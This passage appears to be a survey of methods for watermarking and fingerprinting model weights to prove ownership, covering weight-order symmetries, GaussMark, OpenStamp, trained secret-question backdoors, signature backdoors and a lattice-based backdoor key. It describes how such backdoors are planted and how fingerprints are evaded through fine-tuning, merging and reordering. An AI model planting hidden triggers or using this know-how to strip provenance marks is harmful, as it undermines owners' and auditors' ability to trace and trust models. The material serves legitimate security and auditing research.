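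*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses such symmetries to give each customer a slightly different copy of a model, so that the owner can tell whose copy leaked. The method uses only a small part of the capacity. For each block of a layer, the owner picks one of 256 prepared orders, which stores one byte. To read the byte, the owner applies all 256 orders to the original weights and finds which result is closest to the leaked weights. With two bytes in each of its 32 layers, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model carries 64 bytes.

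Transformers have other symmetries. The owner can multiply the scale factors of a normalisation step by some numbers and divide the weights that follow by the same numbers. In attention, the owner can multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and another by the inverse, so the two cancel. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) applies all three kinds of change throughout a model and undoes their effect at the output layer.

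The outputs are identical in exact arithmetic, but rounding changes some of them in practice. With 16-bit weights, combining the symmetries changed 1.8% of next-token predictions, and reordering alone changed 0.2%. Fernandez and colleagues recovered every byte after fine-tuning, and also after setting half of the weights to zero. Eight matching bytes out of 64 would be strong evidence, because the probability of that many matching by chance is about one in 100 million.

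However, Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who knows the method can reorder the units again without harming the model. The owner could still show that the file was an unauthorised copy, but not who had leaked it.

*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposes putting reordered units back in order by identifying each one from its outputs on chosen inputs. This recovers a mark stored in the values of the weights, but not one stored in their order, because restoring the original order erases the message. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) instead puts the mark in quantities that reordering doesn't affect. Its detector still found every mark after random reordering, but the tests used AlexNet, an old and fairly small image classifier.

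An owner can also compare how two models process the same inputs, which requires no planted fingerprint and so leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this comparison separates related from unrelated language models even after fine-tuning, merging and reordering. But similarity alone does not show which model came first, and the owner has no secret that could prove it.

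### Small keyed changes to the weights

If a suspect keeps the weights private, the owner can examine only the text the model produces. The owner can then detect a mark only if it changes that text.

In *GaussMark* (2025), Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari add a little Gaussian noise ξ to the weights θ of one layer. The noise is the key. To test a text y, the owner computes

ψ = ξ · ∇ log p_θ(y) / (σ ‖∇ log p_θ(y)‖),

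where ∇ log p_θ(y) is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the text's probability the most, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Adding ξ makes a text more probable if ξ points partly in that direction, so text from the marked model tends to have a high ψ.

If a text is independent of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a 1% false-alarm rate, whether a person or another model wrote the text. This guarantee fails if the claimant chooses the key after seeing the text, since they could point ξ along the gradient and pass every time, so an auditor should accept only keys that the owner registered in advance.

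Unlike the unbiased watermarks, GaussMark changes the output distribution even when averaged over keys. Block and colleagues consider total variation distance too strict a standard, because human readers can't notice such small changes. *MarkTune* (2025) reduces the loss of quality by fine-tuning the model with ψ as a reward, instead of relying on random noise alone.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds a version of the red-green watermark into a model's weights. It changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The change is a product of three matrices. The first maps the internal state to a representation of meaning, the second maps that representation to a mixture of fixed green lists, and the third raises the scores of the tokens on those lists. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which helps the watermark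 survive paraphrasing.

OpenStamp's detector adds up log(q/p) over the tokens, where q is a token's probability under the marked model and p is its probability under the original. The owner must keep the original private, because anyone who had both models could subtract one set of weights from the other and find the mark. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

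Bakshi and colleagues compared the method with GaussMark, with a 2024 scheme by Christ, Gunn, Malkin and Raykova that adds noise to the last layer's biases, and with a model that learned a red-green watermark from another model's text. The table shows the share of 200-token texts detected on Llama 2 7B at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns show detection after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

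| Mark | Before changes | 4-bit weights | Fine-tuned, news text | Fine-tuned, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Noise in the biases | 99.4% | 99.4% | 97% | 71% |
| Learned red-green | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 78% | 30% |

All four marks survived quantization. Fine-tuning weakened them mainly on the kind of text the model had just learned to write. A thief might try to replace OpenStamp's marked layer, but that would take a lot of training. After training a new last layer on 800 million tokens, Bakshi and colleagues still measured a perplexity of 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

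*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, November 2026) reported less favourable results. The test detected OpenStamp in 86–95% of texts after 8-bit quantization or 30% pruning. After only 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the rate fell to 28.8% for a Llama model and 11.6% for a Mistral model. The texts had only 64 tokens, which probably explains part of why the results were less favourable.

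They also give a formula for the damage. If d(w) is the amount the watermark adds to the score of token w, and r(w) is the amount a later modification adds, the average evidence per token changes by approximately

Cov(d(w), r(w)),

the covariance of the two under the marked model. Rounding errors have little to do with which tokens the watermark favours, so the covariance should be small. Training on ordinary text, by contrast, teaches the model to use words at their ordinary rates, which lowers the scores of the favoured tokens. The formula closely matched the average loss of evidence after fine-tuning in both models. Shekhar and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the rate of missed texts, but in all eight cases it came out at 100%, which guarantees nothing.

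The false-alarm rate is harder to bound than for GaussMark. For text drawn from the original model, the probability that the total score reaches τ is at most e^(−τ), so a threshold of 6.9 allows at most one false alarm in a thousand. This bound doesn't cover text written by people or other models, and Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score has no universally valid p-value. Shekhar and colleagues saw no false alarms in 500 texts from each original model, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

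Merging a watermarked model with another model can also make the watermark harder to detect. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that GaussMark was detectable in 89% of texts from a Llama 3.1 model, but in only about 34% after that model was merged equally with a second one.

### Secret questions with unusual answers

An owner can also train the model to give particular answers to secret questions. These trained responses are technically backdoors, and researchers have used them to prove ownership of image classifiers since 2018.

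Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, looked for answers that are distinctive but don't disturb the model much. For each question, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones that together made up 80%, and picked one of the next three at random. This gave a sensible but uncommon answer, which the original model would have given about 1.4% of the time. They put 24,576 of these fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with little loss of performance. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived fine-tuning on instructions, compared with 9% when the answers were random words. With 8,192, more than 60% survived.

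Suppose the owner picks each answer from k candidates, asks M questions and claims the model if more than m answers match. The probability of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, M = 100 and m = 60, this is about one in 1.5 million. The formula assumes that the host does not know the random choices. The host may recognise a question it has seen before, so each question can be used in only one test. At 100 questions per test, 24,576 fingerprints are enough for about 245 tests.

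Using many fingerprints also helps if several customers compare their copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. The owner can give each fingerprint to a random selection of customers, so that all the conspirators share some fingerprints. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three conspirators, the owner almost always identified at least one of them when there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

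The owner could also cheat by asking someone else's model a few questions and presenting its answers as a fingerprint. Chain & Hash, a 2024 scheme, makes this harder by using a hash function to assign each question one of 256 answers. In the version that *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests, the owner asks ten questions and needs two matches. An unrelated model would pass about once in 1,500 tries if its answers were random draws from the 256. That may be enough for a single honest test, but a dishonest claimant could try a few thousand sets of questions until one worked. An auditor should therefore require the owner to register the questions before the test, as with GaussMark's key.

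Some trigger-based fingerprints survive merging better than marks in ordinary text. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads an identifier over many answers with an error-correcting code. The owner could recover the identifier every time across three model families and four merging methods, even though the marked model contributed only 40% of the merge. But a fingerprint that survives ordinary changes may not survive a host who is trying to evade it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues evaded all ten published schemes they attacked, eight of them completely, and the models remained useful.

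Ngo and colleagues use the signature backdoor for the same purpose. The owner signs a few inputs, and a third-party auditor checks that the model gives the agreed wrong answers to them. A signature on one input does not help anyone sign another, so the owner can show some without giving away the signing key. Fine-tuning does not weaken the mark, because the signature check is separate from the trained weights. For the same reason, a thief who has the model file can find the check and remove it.

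### Watermarks that pass to a student

A competitor can copy a model without having its weights by training a new model, the student, on its answers. Secret questions and signature checks usually do not carry over to the student, because ordinary answers do not contain them. A watermark in the answers can carry over. The learned red-green model in the table above is such a student. It learned to favour green tokens from its teacher's text, although nobody programmed its sampler to do so.

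Student models can also learn unbiased watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* includes students trained to imitate Gumbel-max sampling and the secret-list watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues. These models learn from the same differences that an outsider can find by repeating prompts under a fixed key.

The undetectable watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir should not pass to a student in this way. Its random choices depend on the whole opening of a response, which almost never recurs. To mark a new text, the student would have to predict the pseudorandom function on an input it had never seen, which no efficient training procedure can do. It could only repeat marked passages it had memorised. So an operator who wants the watermark to reveal unauthorised students needs one with contexts that recur, but outsiders can then find it too.

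Learned marks are also easy to lose. *OpenMarkX* (2025) presents a mark of this type that was detectable in 92% of texts, on average over three models. On one of them, a Llama model, merging the marked model in equal parts with the original lowered the rate to 28%, and 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems lowered it to 17%. The older methods it was compared with were detectable in at most 14% of texts after merging and 8% after fine-tuning. A student can also test positive without anyone having copied the teacher on purpose, because watermarked text from Gemini and Claude is now all over the web and the student may have learned the mark from ordinary web pages.

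### A backdoor key as proof of ownership

None of these designs combines a nearly unchanged output distribution with a proof that outsiders provably can't forge and a mark that a thief can't find in the file. Bogdanov and colleagues achieve this for the networks covered by their backdoor theorem, which have a fixed random first layer. Their ownership theorem states that any efficient training procedure for such networks has an authenticated version, which delivers a short proof π along with the model. It has three properties:

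1. The authenticated model is as close to the ordinary one as in the backdoor theorem, with a total variation distance of about √(m/n) if the first layer compresses n inputs to m values.
2. A public test always accepts π.
3. No efficient algorithm can produce a proof that the test accepts, except with negligible probability, even if it has all the weights.

The proof π is the backdoor key, the vector z of +1s and −1s for which the first layer's output Az is almost zero. The public test asks the model for its outputs on two inputs, z and the all-zero vector, and checks whether

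‖M(z) − M(0)‖ ≤ δ.

The owner passes because the two inputs differ by z and therefore collide. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient user can find such a collision without z. The threshold δ must lie between the distance the owner can achieve and the distance everyone else can. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the factor 2^(n/m) in the ratio of these distances is about 10³⁰, so δ can take a wide range of values.

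The test needs only black-box access and, unlike the seed check, no trusted copy of the model. But whoever runs the model sees z and can then use it to claim ownership. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner convince others that they know a suitable z without revealing it. The owner could then prove the claim any number of times, and nobody could build a new proof from the old ones. The researchers expect this to be practical because the test runs the model only twice.

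These two advantages are hard to combine. A zero-knowledge proof applies to a particular set of weights, so the verifier needs those weights or a binding commitment to them. If the suspect only offers access to the model through a server and refuses to cooperate, the owner has to send z itself.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens if a thief changes the first layer. In the paper's test with n = 100 and m = 10, random changes of about 0.001 to each weight, whose typical size is 1, would increase the length of Az from almost zero to about 0.03. The best published algorithm tested got Az about as short without the key, so the proof would be worthless. The proof still works if only the later layers are fine-tuned, provided that they still roughly preserve distances. But it would then also work for a different network that someone else had built on the same first layer, so it shows who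 knows that layer's secret but not who did the rest of the training.

The table compares the designs on the five requirements.

| Design | Behaviour unchanged | Reliable test | Hard to forge | Survives fine-tuning | Secret stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, with the original weights | No, nothing shows which order came first | Yes, but anyone can reorder again | No, verifiers need the original weights |
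| GaussMark | Slightly changed | Yes, with exact p-values | Only if the owner registers the key first | Partly | Only if others trust the owner's detector |
| OpenStamp | Slightly changed | Yes, but without general p-values | Only if the owner registers both models first | Partly | Only if others trust the owner's detector |
| Secret questions | Slightly changed | Yes, with enough questions | Only if the owner registers them first | Mostly | No, each test uses up questions |
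| Signature check | Yes, except on signed inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a thief can cut it out | Yes |
| Watermark learned by a student | Changed | Shows only that the student saw marked text | No, anyone can train on marked text | Poorly | Only if others trust the owner's detector |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Almost exactly | Yes, with two queries | Yes, if lattice problems are hard | Only if the first layer stays fixed | Yes, with zero-knowledge proofs |

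### Should an auditor welcome it?

Authenticated and backdoored training are the same procedure, which plants z in the first layer and gives it to the trainer. The resulting models have exactly the same distribution and differ only in what the trainer intends to do with z, so an auditor can't find a test that accepts fingerprinted models and rejects backdoored ones.

There are still good reasons to accept such fingerprints. They would let an auditor trace a leaked model to its source without relying on the owner's word, and they barely affect the model otherwise. Networks of this type without a fingerprint also contain vectors like z, but only the trainer of a fingerprinted model has one ready to use, for example against a filter that compares pictures. If someone steals z, the owner can replace it only by drawing a new first layer and retraining the rest of the network.

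An owner can announce that a model has a fingerprint and publish a hash of z, which also links the secret to the owner's name and a date. Customers then know that somebody holds a key, but not whether the owner has planted only one, and no test of the weights could reliably settle that. Publishing z itself would let everyone produce collisions.

A better arrangement is for a third party to generate the first layer together with z, give the trainer only the layer, and keep z. The trainer then can't produce collisions, by the third property of the theorem. The third party can also check that the delivered model contains the layer it supplied, which rules out a second key planted there by the trainer. Unlike a fingerprint planted by the trainer, this arrangement is compatible with the earlier defence in which the client supplies the random numbers. However, customers have to trust the third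 party not to misuse or lose the key, and someone has to record which trainer received which layer.

The trust this requires depends on what the key can do. Knowing the order of the hidden units gives no control over the outputs, and GaussMark's key only helps to recognise text. A secret question makes the model produce one odd but harmless word. The key of Bogdanov and colleagues works on every input, but it can only make the model treat two inputs alike, which matters little in a system that never relies on such comparisons for security. A signature check can produce whatever its designer built in, but an auditor with the weights can read what it will produce.

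An auditor should therefore prefer the weakest key that can prove where the model came from. A fingerprint of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues describe is acceptable if the owner discloses it beforehand, an independent party generates and holds the key, and collisions would do no harm where the model is used. If the trainer alone holds the key, the auditor should treat the model as backdoored, even if the trainer calls the key a proof of ownership.
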